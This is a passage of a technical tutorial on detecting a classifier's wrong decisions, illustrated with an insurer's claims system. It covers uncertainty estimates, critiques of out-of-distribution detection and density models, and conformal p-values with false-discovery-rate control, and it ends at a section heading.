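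One way to tell these properties apart is to use a deep ensemble, several copies of a network each trained from a different random starting point. The copies tend to agree where the training data constrain the answer and may differ elsewhere. Bayesian methods instead put a probability distribution over the network's parameters and compare the outputs of networks drawn from it. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation by switching off random parts of one trained network on each of several passes. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, chose it because it works on many existing networks without retraining.

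The usual formula for separating the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, H, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. If M networks give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, and p̄ is their average, then

H(p̄) = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that remains within each network. The remainder, I, is the epistemic part and measures how much the networks disagree. Ten networks might judge three claims as follows.

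| Claim | Probability that the policy covers it | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp ceiling | 50% from all ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Drone and greenhouse | 99% from five, 1% from five | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Cracked windscreen, wrongly refused | 1% from all ten | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The ceiling and drone claims have the same total uncertainty but need different remedies. The insurer could collect more drone claims for training, whereas someone needs to inspect the pipe for the ceiling claim. The windscreen claim has almost no uncertainty of either kind, but it is the one the system got wrong.

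In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty do not separate this neatly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) applied the formula on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the two estimates were strongly correlated for most methods. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither this formula nor a rival one separated the two kinds. Deep ensembles came closest, with sound epistemic estimates on ImageNet, but their aleatoric estimates still responded to epistemic uncertainty. The paper also notes that people often have information that the model lacks. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for the system, and an adjuster may be able to resolve it by phoning the plumber.

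Epistemic uncertainty estimates can also become small as models grow, even when training data are limited. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses this finding by Fellaji and Pennerath. An insurer that moved to a larger network could see its estimates fall without having collected any new claims.

### The case for using uncertainty to find unfamiliar inputs

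*Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) argues that an unfamiliar input should show up as epistemic uncertainty if it lies far from all the training data, or as aleatoric uncertainty if it lies between known classes.

One demonstration used two crescent-shaped classes of points and three clusters of outsiders. A detector based on distance from the training data found only the most remote cluster, while one based on the labels of neighbouring points found only the cluster between the classes. A combination of four such detectors caught 99.55% of the outsiders at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar points.

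With a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and the same 95% threshold, the combination detected 83.2% of images of house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the network's top probability alone. It detected only 51.1% of images of seas, roads, bees and butterflies, which resemble CIFAR-10's own ships, cars and birds. The combination's weights came from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although Kaur and colleagues report similar results with artificially altered training images instead of the unfamiliar ones.

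*Epistemic Deep Learning* also uses epistemic uncertainty to find unfamiliar inputs. Its network assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes, which yields a range of probabilities for each class. A wide range indicates that the network has too little evidence to choose a class.

### Li and colleagues' objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, regard the whole approach as misconceived. Their argument has four steps.

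1. A classifier trained on a fixed set of classes has no reason to learn features that do not help to tell those classes apart.
2. The distance between a new input's features and the training features therefore shows only whether the input is unusual in the respects that the classifier has learned. An input from elsewhere can be perfectly ordinary in those respects.
3. The classifier's output probabilities show how hard it is to choose among the known labels. A familiar input can be hard to label, and a foreign one can be easy.
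4. Neither quantity is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution, so some errors will remain however cleverly a detector uses them.

An experiment with ResNet-18, a standard image network, illustrates the problem with features. The network was trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and classified about 95% of these images correctly. The experiment then tested whether dogs could be detected by their Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the nearest class's average features, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats.

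The detector's AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate, was 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen dog image would have a greater distance than a randomly chosen familiar image about 54% of the time. Similarly, a system trained to sort car claims into windscreen damage, collision and theft might treat a cracked boat window as an ordinary windscreen claim, because it never had to distinguish boats from cars.

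The tests on larger networks matter more than the dogs-and-cats example, which is easy to criticize. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on their features, using labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder sets. Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error, meaning that the features lack the information any detector would need. The gap is only an estimate of that error, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

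Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped detect one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. An insurer would have to know what kind of foreign claim to expect before choosing which features to watch.

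The output probabilities failed in both predicted ways. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits. The networks were uncertain about these images, and detectors distinguished them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, detectors based on the outputs accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 networks.

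The figures were even higher in a test on text, where the language model BART, trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. However, one of these datasets, SNLI, uses the same task with different sentences, and BART may have classified many of its examples correctly. Accepting those examples is a failure only if the aim is to detect which dataset a sentence comes from.

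*TERMon* (2026), which monitors small networks on hardware, found the same overlap. Some ordinary CIFAR-10 images are hard to classify and produce low confidence, as do photographs of house numbers. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a reference detector using eight measurements of the network's behaviour caught only 4.9% of the house numbers. TERMon's own detector caught 13.6% at about the same false alarm rate. That is too few for judging single images, but a batch of 100 house numbers would produce about 14 flags instead of the usual one, enough to suggest that the source of the images has changed.

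### Ensembles, larger models and outlier exposure

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having seen too little, is the wrong measure of unfamiliarity because it shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a model would become certain of its parameters and have no epistemic uncertainty left, but it could still encounter things that are none of the three. They tested this with a Bayesian classifier for those classes that used features from a network trained on ImageNet. As they added training data, its detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of a classifier with no epistemic uncertainty.

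The conclusion is broader than the test supports, because the test's Bayesian part was a single linear layer, whose parameters enough data will eventually determine. Flexible models can agree on all the training data and still disagree elsewhere, so their epistemic uncertainty may persist outside that data. However, the evidence that uncertainty estimates shrink as networks grow gives some reason to doubt that it reliably persists in practice.

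Larger models reduced the problem, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models. The largest, a version of DINOv2, had been trained on images from across the internet. Even with that model's features, the oracle's AUROC on the hard ImageNet test was more than five percentage points below perfect, and the best practical detector scored well below the oracle. Detectors that combined features with output probabilities did not consistently beat those that used only one of the two.

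Outlier exposure instead trains the classifier to be uncertain about a large set of outside images. This improved detection of new classes in most tests, but not for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%, because the classifier had learned to be uncertain about inputs it could otherwise have handled. An insurer that adopted it might find more foreign claims but make worse decisions on ordinary claims with blurry photographs.

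Adding a class for "anything else" worked only for things similar to the examples in that class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", could also classify bottles and cans as "anything else". It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Why a perfect density model is not enough

A monitor can instead model the training data directly, without a classifier. A density model estimates how much probability lies around each possible input, and the monitor can flag inputs where the density is low. In practice, these models have failures of their own. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better estimation would not eliminate these failures, because density depends on the representation chosen for the data.

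Density is probability per unit of some scale. Stretching part of the scale spreads the same probability over more units and lowers the density there, while compressing it raises the density. If z is a new way of writing x, then

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|.

Suppose the insurer's claims average $1,000 and their amounts, in thousands of dollars, have the density p(x) = e^(−x). This density is exact, so there is no estimation error. A second analyst uses the logarithm, z = ln x. Since dz/dx = 1/x, the density on the new scale is xe^(−x). A third analyst replaces each amount by its rank, the share of claims that are no larger.

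| Claim | Density in dollars | Density in log dollars | Density by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 1 |
| $5,000 | 0.007 | 0.034 | 1 |

The $10 claim is the most ordinary of the three when measured in dollars and the most anomalous when measured in log dollars. All three analysts have a perfect model of the same claims. If each flags the 5% of claims with the lowest density, the one working in dollars flags every claim above about $3,000, while the one working in logarithms flags claims below $42 or above roughly $4,800. Out of 10,000 claims, these two analysts flag 500 each, but only about 85 claims are on both lists. The analyst working with ranks finds no anomalies, because every rank has the same density.

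Le Lan and Dinh hold that an ideal detector should give the same answer however one expresses the data, provided that the conversion is continuous and reversible and so loses no information. They prove that methods based on density can violate this principle to almost any degree. For a desired set of positive scores s(x) that stay above some minimum, there is a conversion that makes the new density equal to s(x) everywhere. In one dimension it is

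z = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt,

since dz/dx is then p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by this leaves s(x). A further result covers data with two or more dimensions. There one can swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Knowing that the data follow a standard bell curve, for example, does not settle which cases are the outliers.

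The paper also describes an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with a few white ones that most people would pick out as anomalies. The white pixels have the same density as the black ones because they are concentrated in a small range of colours. A particular shade of dark grey has the lowest density. The example is weaker evidence against density-based detection than it looks, because the densities in the paper imply about 16 white pixels and only one or two grey ones (the printed share of white pixels, 1001⁻³, appears to be a slip for 1/1001). The density model thus picks out the rarer colour, while people pick out the one that looks most different from the rest.

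Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that hardly anyone designs inputs to mislead a density model, but they argue that inputs reflect earlier choices, such as camera settings and image compression, that nobody made with anomaly detection in mind. The choice between dollars and log dollars is just as routine. It would also affect an isolation forest, because the scale determines where the random splits are likely to fall.

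They suggest comparing two densities, one for normal cases and one for the anomalies that the user expects. Changing the scale multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. If the insurer expects anomalous claims to average $3,000 and follow the same kind of curve, their density is e^(−x/3)/3. Relative to normal claims, this is 0.34 at $10, 0.65 at $1,000 and 9.3 at $5,000, whichever scale the analyst uses. However, the insurer has to guess what the anomalies look like. Flagging low density also involves a guess, but implicitly. It treats anomalies as spread evenly over dollars if the analyst uses the dollar scale, and evenly over orders of magnitude if the analyst uses the log scale.

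Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an example in which a better density model is a worse detector. Normal cases follow a bell curve centred at 0 and foreign cases one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the normal cases flags points far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly places the centre far to the left would in effect rank the points from left to right and reach 0.921. It does better because foreign cases are mostly on the right, so nearly all flags on the far left are false alarms. Li and colleagues found the same conflict in ImageNet features. As they made a density model fit the familiar images less well, its detection of unfamiliar ones steadily improved.

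### Predicting wrong decisions

These objections concern detecting inputs from outside the training distribution, which an insurer may not need to do if the system decides them correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* recommends judging any monitor that reads a network's internal values or outputs by how well it predicts errors, because such a monitor cannot distinguish unusual values caused by an unusual input from those caused by the network processing a normal input incorrectly.

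Label uncertainty is much more relevant for finding errors. If a system's probabilities are calibrated, the chance that its decision is wrong is 1 minus the probability of the label it chose. At 50%, as with the damp ceiling, it will be wrong half the time whichever label it chooses. Flagging the ImageNet photographs with several objects is a false alarm when the goal is to find foreign images, but it makes sense when the goal is to find errors, because the network may easily choose a label other than the recorded one.

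New classes are still a problem. A network trained to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks misclassifies every dog, so a monitor that doesn't flag dogs will miss those errors. Calibration on familiar cases doesn't prevent this. Li and colleagues distinguish new classes from milder changes, such as noisy images or scans from another hospital, which they think it is often better for a system to handle than to flag.

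Evidence generally favours simple scores for predicting errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and reports that elaborate scores rarely beat those computed directly from a network's outputs, such as its top probability. It also cites a comparison on medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best across all settings.

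Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested monitors on both tasks at once. A monitor had to accept familiar images that the network classified correctly and reject both misclassified images and images from new classes. The table gives the error rate among accepted images, averaged as the share of familiar images accepted rises from almost none to all. "Near" images resemble the training classes and "far" ones do not. CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in 100 classes.

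| Training data and new images | Top probability | Mahalanobis distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 20.3% | 34.0% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 36.8% | 46.5% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, near | 24.1% | 25.2% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, far | 9.8% | 9.9% | 7.7% |

Rates can be compared only within a row, since they also depend on how many new images each test includes. The top probability did at least as well as distance in every row. Adding distance to the top probability reduced the error rate by about a fifth for far images on ImageNet but made hardly any difference for near images on CIFAR-100. Other detectors helped more in some tests. For far images on CIFAR-100, the best detector to combine with the top probability lowered the rate to 31.3%.

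The figures for two scores are optimistic because the evaluation used the best pair of thresholds for each level of acceptance, chosen after seeing the test data. Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on CIFAR-100 with a different detector, ReAct. They chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the source of new images, then tested on handwritten digits. Using both scores raised F1 from 24.4% to 26.0%. With thresholds chosen on the digits themselves, F1 would have risen from 27.2% to 31.9%. Most of the apparent gain therefore depended on knowing what the new images would be, and an insurer setting a threshold for next month's claims doesn't have that kind of knowledge.

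In another case from the study, training with CutMix, a method that pastes parts of images into one another, slightly improved a network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and made foreign images of handwritten digits easier to detect. But the network's top probability became a poorer guide to which familiar images it had misclassified. On the combined test with near images, the average error rate rose from 20.2% to 25.8%. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the detection of foreign inputs would have chosen the less reliable network.

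A claims system may also consist of several models, and errors in one do not always affect the final decision. Wang and colleagues tested four multi-model systems, for driving, object tracking, speech recognition and dialogue, on artificially corrupted data. Rejecting cases based on both unfamiliarity and uncertainty improved performance by up to 38%, the best result from a study with more than 700 experimental configurations. However, some components' scores correlated only weakly with errors in the system's final output. If an insurer's system reads a photograph, estimates the repair cost and then applies the policy's rules, a blurry photograph may make the first step very uncertain without changing whether the policy covers the damage.

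## Conformal p-values and the control of false flags

Calibrated probabilities require labelled mistakes, which are scarce, but correct decisions are easier to collect. A monitor that learns only from correct decisions can't estimate the chance of a mistake, but it can limit how often it flags correct decisions. Conformal p-values provide this limit for any anomaly score, even a poor one.

### P-values and exchangeability

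A p-value measures how surprising an observation would be if some assumption, called the null hypothesis, were true. Here the null hypothesis is that a new claim comes from the same source as a reference set of past claims that reviewers found to be correctly decided. A p-value p is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis holds,

P(p ≤ t) ≤ t

for every t between 0 and 1. An insurer that flags every claim with a p-value of at most 0.05 will then flag no more than 5% of the claims that do come from the same source, on average.

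Conformal p-values are valid if the new claim and the reference claims are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call exchangeability the fundamental property that conformal methods need. It is weaker than the usual assumption that cases are independent draws from one distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely. Claims are not exchangeable if the reference set dates from July and the new claims from January, because burst pipes are more common in winter.

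### Calculating a conformal p-value

The insurer splits its correctly decided claims into two parts. It trains an isolation forest on one part and uses the forest to score the other, which becomes the reference set. With n reference claims, the p-value of a new claim is

p = (1 + number of reference claims that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 reference claims score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

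This is valid because, if the new claim and the 999 others are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new claim is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Its p-value is at most 0.005 exactly when it ranks among the top five, which has a probability of 5/1,000. The added 1 counts the new claim itself. Without it, a claim that ranked above every reference claim would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of past claims could justify.

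This argument holds however the score works. A detector that gave every claim a random number would also produce valid p-values, although they would be useless for finding mistakes. But the same fixed rule has to score both the reference claims and the new one. The insurer therefore can't reuse the training claims as its reference set, because the forest has already adapted to them. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that some detectors in the software library PyOD, including COPOD and ECOD, don't keep a fixed scoring rule after training. Conformal p-values computed from their scores are not valid.

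### What a p-value of 0.005 does not mean

About 50 of the 9,950 correct decisions each day will have a p-value of 0.005 or less, because 0.5% of correct decisions must. If all 50 wrong decisions also have p-values that low, half of the decisions in this group are wrong. If the detector is no better than chance, only one in 200 is wrong. Since the p-value is the same in both cases, a p-value of 0.005 does not mean that the decision has a 0.5% chance of being right.

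The guarantee also covers fewer false flags than the insurer might expect, because it limits only flags on claims from the same source as the reference set. The dented-door claims from the competitor's customers come from a different source, so the monitor could flag all of them without violating the guarantee, even though the system decides them correctly. The insurer can read the guarantee as a limit on flagged correct decisions only by assuming that today's correct decisions are exchangeable with those in the reference set, as the calculations below do. The guarantee also doesn't help with the wrongly refused windscreen claim, which looks ordinary and so has a large p-value.

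### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Flagging every claim with a p-value of at most 0.05 would produce about 498 false flags a day, as in the table at the start. Reviewers care more about the share of their flags that are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this share,

FDR = E[false flags / max(1, all flags)],

where a day without flags counts as zero. A procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 keeps it below a chosen level α.

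1. Sort the p-values of the m claims from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m.
3. Flag the k claims with the smallest p-values, or none if no such k exists.

If the insurer flags every claim with a p-value of at most t, it should expect no more than about mt false flags. If it flags k claims, the estimated share of false flags is mt/k. The procedure chooses the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below α.

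With 10,000 claims and a target of 10%, the procedure can flag k claims only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/100,000. If the reference set has 999 claims, no p-value can be smaller than 0.001, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 claims reach that value. Even if all 50 wrong decisions ranked above the entire reference set, only about ten correct decisions would also reach 0.001. That makes about 60 in total, so the procedure would usually flag nothing.

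With 9,999 reference claims, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. Suppose again that every wrong decision outranks the whole reference set.

| Cut-off | Flags required | Wrong decisions below it | Correct decisions below it, on average | Enough flags? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 50 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.0004 | 40 | 50 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.0005 | 50 | 50 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.0006 | 60 | 50 | 6 | No |
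| 0.0010 | 100 | 50 | 10 | No |

The procedure therefore flags about 55 claims, 5 of them falsely. In general, whenever it flags any claims, it flags at least m/(α(n + 1)), so rarer mistakes require a larger reference set. To find 50 perfectly separated mistakes among 10,000 claims, the insurer needs at least 1,999 reference claims.

Real scores separate mistakes from correct decisions far less well, and a 10% target is too strict for a detector like the isolation forest in the earlier table. Only three claims scored 0.8. Their p-values could be as low as 0.0001, but the procedure flags claims at that level only if there are at least ten. About 0.9% of correct decisions score 0.7 or higher, so the procedure would flag claims at that score only if there were more than 900 of them, and there are only 103. It would therefore flag nothing. The guarantee would hold, but the insurer would find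 no mistakes, whereas reviewing the 50 highest-scoring claims would have found about six.

### Why a shared reference set matters

The usual proof that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values that share a reference set are not independent. If the reference set contains unusually many high-scoring claims, the p-values of all new claims rise together, and if unusually few, they all fall. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) worked out how this dependence affects common statistical procedures.

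They show that the correlation between the p-values of any two correct decisions is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of reference claims, and that applying the same function to both p-values, such as a logarithm, doesn't change it. With 999 reference claims the correlation is only about 0.001, but its effect accumulates when a test combines thousands of p-values.

Fisher's combination test is one such test, and an insurer might use it to raise an alarm when a batch of claims contains anomalies. It adds up −2 ln p over all m claims and compares the total with a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. The total would follow this distribution if the p-values were independent and the batch contained no anomalies. With n reference claims, the correlation between the p-values multiplies the variance of the total by about 1 + m/n. If there are three times as many new claims as reference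 claims, the variance is about four times what the test assumes, and the standard deviation is about twice as large. A threshold meant to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, for a false alarm probability of 5%, then lies only about 0.82 standard deviations above it, which raises the probability to about 20.5%.

As the ratio grows, this probability approaches 50%. For 10,000 claims a day, it would be about 12% with 9,999 reference claims and 31% with 999. These figures are averages over possible reference sets, and some sets give much higher probabilities. At a ratio of three to one, a tenth of reference sets give a false alarm probability of 71.7% or more.

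Bates and colleagues correct the total by adding 2m(√(1 + m/n) − 1) and then dividing by √(1 + m/n). The added term keeps the mean at 2m after the division. Dividing alone would shrink the mean and make the test too cautious.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs no correction. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values satisfy positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, a larger p-value for one correct decision can only make larger p-values for the other claims more likely. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli had already proved that under this condition the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below π₀α, where π₀ is the share of new claims for which the null hypothesis is true. Intuitively, a bad reference set puts many false flags in the same batch, but the share of the batch's flags that are false can't exceed 100%, whereas Fisher's total has no such limit.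 *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) relies on the same result to apply the procedure directly to conformal p-values.

When anomalies are common, π₀α is well below the target and the procedure is stricter than it needs to be. John Storey's correction estimates π₀ from the number of large p-values and relaxes the target accordingly. The correction can fail for some positively dependent p-values, but Bates and colleagues prove that it works for conformal ones. It would make almost no difference to the insurer, whose π₀ is 0.995.

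### Validity for one's own reference set

The guarantees so far are averages over all the reference sets an insurer might have drawn. In practice, the insurer draws one set and uses it every day, so an unlucky draw produces too many false flags until someone replaces the set.

If scores have no ties, the false alarm rate for a given reference set follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1) times the cut-off, rounded down. With 999 reference claims and a cut-off of 0.05, the rate averages 5%, but for 95% of reference sets it falls between about 3.7% and 6.4%, or roughly 370 to 640 false flags a day. At a cut-off of 0.005, the range is 0.16% to 1.0%, which is much wider relative to the average because the rate depends on only the five highest reference scores.

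Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for the insurer's own reference set with probability 1 − δ. They replace the i-th smallest possible p-value, i/(n + 1), with a larger number bᵢ. They choose these numbers so that, if one draws n random numbers between 0 and 1 and sorts them, the i-th smallest is at most bᵢ for every i at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 1,000 reference claims and δ at 0.1, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.0377, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. These figures use a formula known as the generalized Simes inequality, which is gentle on the small p-values that decide which claims a monitor flags. A cruder method adds the same amount to every p-value and would raise the smallest to about 0.04. (The paper puts it above 0.1, but its formula gives 0.04.)

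The adjustment can make the procedure miss every mistake when it would otherwise find most of them. Suppose that 40 of the insurer's 50 wrong decisions outrank all 9,999 reference claims and the other ten look ordinary. With unadjusted p-values and a target of 10%, the procedure flags about 44 claims, including the 40 mistakes. With the adjustment, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00046, and the procedure can flag claims with that value only if it flags at least 47. Only about 41 claims have a p-value that low, so the procedure flags nothing.

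### Results on real data

Bates and colleagues tested both kinds of p-value on seven benchmark datasets, using an isolation forest, up to 2,000 reference cases and test sets with 10% outliers. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with Storey's correction and a target false discovery rate of 20%. In the table, the 90th percentile is the false discovery rate that one in ten users would exceed if each had a different reference set. The detection rate is the average share of outliers found.

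| Dataset | FDR, 90th percentile, unadjusted | FDR, 90th percentile, adjusted | Detection rate, unadjusted | Detection rate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Cover | 29.7% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
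| ALOI | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With unadjusted p-values, the average false discovery rate was never above 20.2%, so the guarantee on the average held. But on six of the seven datasets, at least a tenth of users would have exceeded the 20% target. The adjustment brought the 90th percentile below 20% or very close to it. It barely lowered the detection rate where the detector was excellent, but eliminated most of it where the detector was mediocre.

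Detection rates ranged from 98% to zero under the same guarantee. On ALOI, the method met the guarantee on false flags by detecting essentially nothing. The insurer's case is also harder than these tests, because only 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, while 10% of the cases in the test sets were outliers.

Testing cases in small batches gave a higher detection rate than testing them one by one. In a second experiment, Bates and colleagues used Fisher's test to combine the p-values in each batch of ten cases, then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the batches with a stricter false discovery rate target of 10%. On the mammography data, unadjusted p-values identified 59.9% of the affected batches, compared with 17.6% of individual outliers in the first experiment. The experiment followed the design of a simulation in which half the cases in an affected batch were outliers, so the gain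 depends on anomalies occurring together. An insurer might see such clusters in claims from a single repair shop, but a reviewer would still have to find the mistakes within the batch.

### Decisions that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all of the day's p-values before it can flag anything, but an insurer that pays claims within seconds has to decide on each flag immediately. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods for making these immediate decisions. Most of them build on alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008. The monitor starts with an error budget, uses some of it on every claim it tests, and gains more whenever it flags one.

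In a version called LORD++, the monitor flags claim number t if its p-value is at most

αₜ = s₀g(t) + (α − s₀)g(t − τ₁) + α[g(t − τ₂) + g(t − τ₃) + …].

Here s₀ is the starting budget, τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the positions of the flags made before claim t, and g is a sequence of weights that never increase and add up to 1. The first flag adds α − s₀ to the budget and each later one adds α. The sum of all thresholds so far therefore never exceeds α times the number of flags (or α if there are none). This sum is an upper estimate of the number of false flags.

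This budget is tight for an insurer with few mistakes. Suppose α is 10%, s₀ is 0.05 and the reference set has 9,999 claims. Until the first flag, the thresholds can only fall and they add up to at most 0.05, so after at most 500 claims they drop below 0.0001, the smallest possible p-value. A monitor that has flagged nothing by then never will, and those 500 claims contain only two or three wrong decisions on average. The budget is much less restrictive once flags come regularly. If a monitor flags 55 claims a day, those flags add 5.5 to the budget, enough for an average threshold of 0.00055 over 10,000 claims. This is close to the cut-off of 0.0005 in the batch example.

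Two refinements, SAFFRON and ADDIS, loosen the budget by estimating how many null hypotheses are true and by allowing for p-values that are larger than they need to be. All three methods control the false discovery rate if the p-values of correct decisions are independent of all others, but sharing a reference set makes them dependent. Lu and colleagues also cite methods that allow dependence, including one for the kind of positive dependence that Bates and colleagues proved. Their own method updates the reference set as labels arrive so that the p-values of correct decisions are independent. It controls a slightly weaker quantity, the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of flags.

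Lu and colleagues' main new idea is to use labels to recover part of the budget. Flagging a wrong decision is never a false flag, so when a reviewer confirms that a decision was wrong, the monitor can recover the budget it used to test that claim. The method also works if labels are late or exist only for flagged claims, as they would at most insurers. Lu and colleagues report substantial gains in simulations and on real data. The insurer would gain less, because only one claim in 200 is decided wrongly and most of the budget goes to testing correct decisions. If the thresholds were about the same for all claims, labels for every mistake would recover only about 0.5% of the budget used.

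### Undetected mistakes in the reference set

All of this assumes that the reference set contains only correct decisions. Checking 9,999 claims would take almost 1,700 hours, so an insurer may be tempted to use last month's claims without reviewing them, which would put about 50 wrong decisions in the reference set.

For the monitor to work, the reference set has to contain a smaller share of mistakes than the decisions being monitored. If the reference set and the new claims contain the same share of mistakes and are otherwise alike, they are exchangeable, and the p-values can't reveal any difference between them. The null hypothesis would then hold for every new claim, including the wrong ones, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a target of 10% would flag one or more claims on at most 10% of days, averaged over reference sets.

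Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analyse the general case. If the reference set contains n₀ normal cases and n₁ undetected anomalies, the false alarm rate at a cut-off of α is at most

α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of those anomalies that score no higher than the top α of the reference set. A reasonable detector gives anomalies high scores, so F is small and the false alarm rate falls below α. The monitor then raises fewer false flags than the insurer allowed and also misses more mistakes.

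The effect reverses if the undetected anomalies look more ordinary than the normal cases, but the false alarm rate rises only slightly when there are few of them. Even if F were 1, the rate would be at most α(1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)), so 50 undetected anomalies among 9,999 reference claims could raise a 5% rate only to about 5.03%. The main harm of contamination is that the monitor detects fewer anomalies.

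Deleting the highest-scoring reference cases without reviewing them removes high-scoring normal cases along with anomalies, which makes new normal cases look more unusual than they are. Bashari and colleagues propose labelling the highest-scoring cases, 50 in their main experiments, and removing only the confirmed anomalies. They compared the two approaches on six image datasets with a target false alarm rate of 1%. The table shows detection relative to detection with the uncleaned reference set.

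| Anomalies in the reference set | False alarms, uncleaned | False alarms, highest scores deleted | False alarms, 50 labelled | Detection, 50 labelled | Detection, fully clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 times | 1.55 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 times | 1.96 times |

With 50 labels, detection was almost as good as with a fully clean reference set unless contamination was high. Using those 50 labels on random cases to build a small clean reference set detected nothing, because no p-value could be smaller than 1/51, or about 2%.

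For the insurer, this would reduce review from 1,700 hours to about eight. However, Bashari and colleagues prove their guarantee only when the number of labels is at most α(n + 1). With 50 labels and 9,999 reference claims, the guarantee covers cut-offs of 0.005 and above, but the Benjamini-Hochberg example used 0.0005. In their experiments, the method kept false alarms at the target even when the number of labels exceeded this limit, but they did not test cut-offs as small as 0.0005. The method also depends on the detector ranking mistakes near the top, and the isolation forest ranks only about six of the 50 there.

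### Bounds on the false flags in one batch

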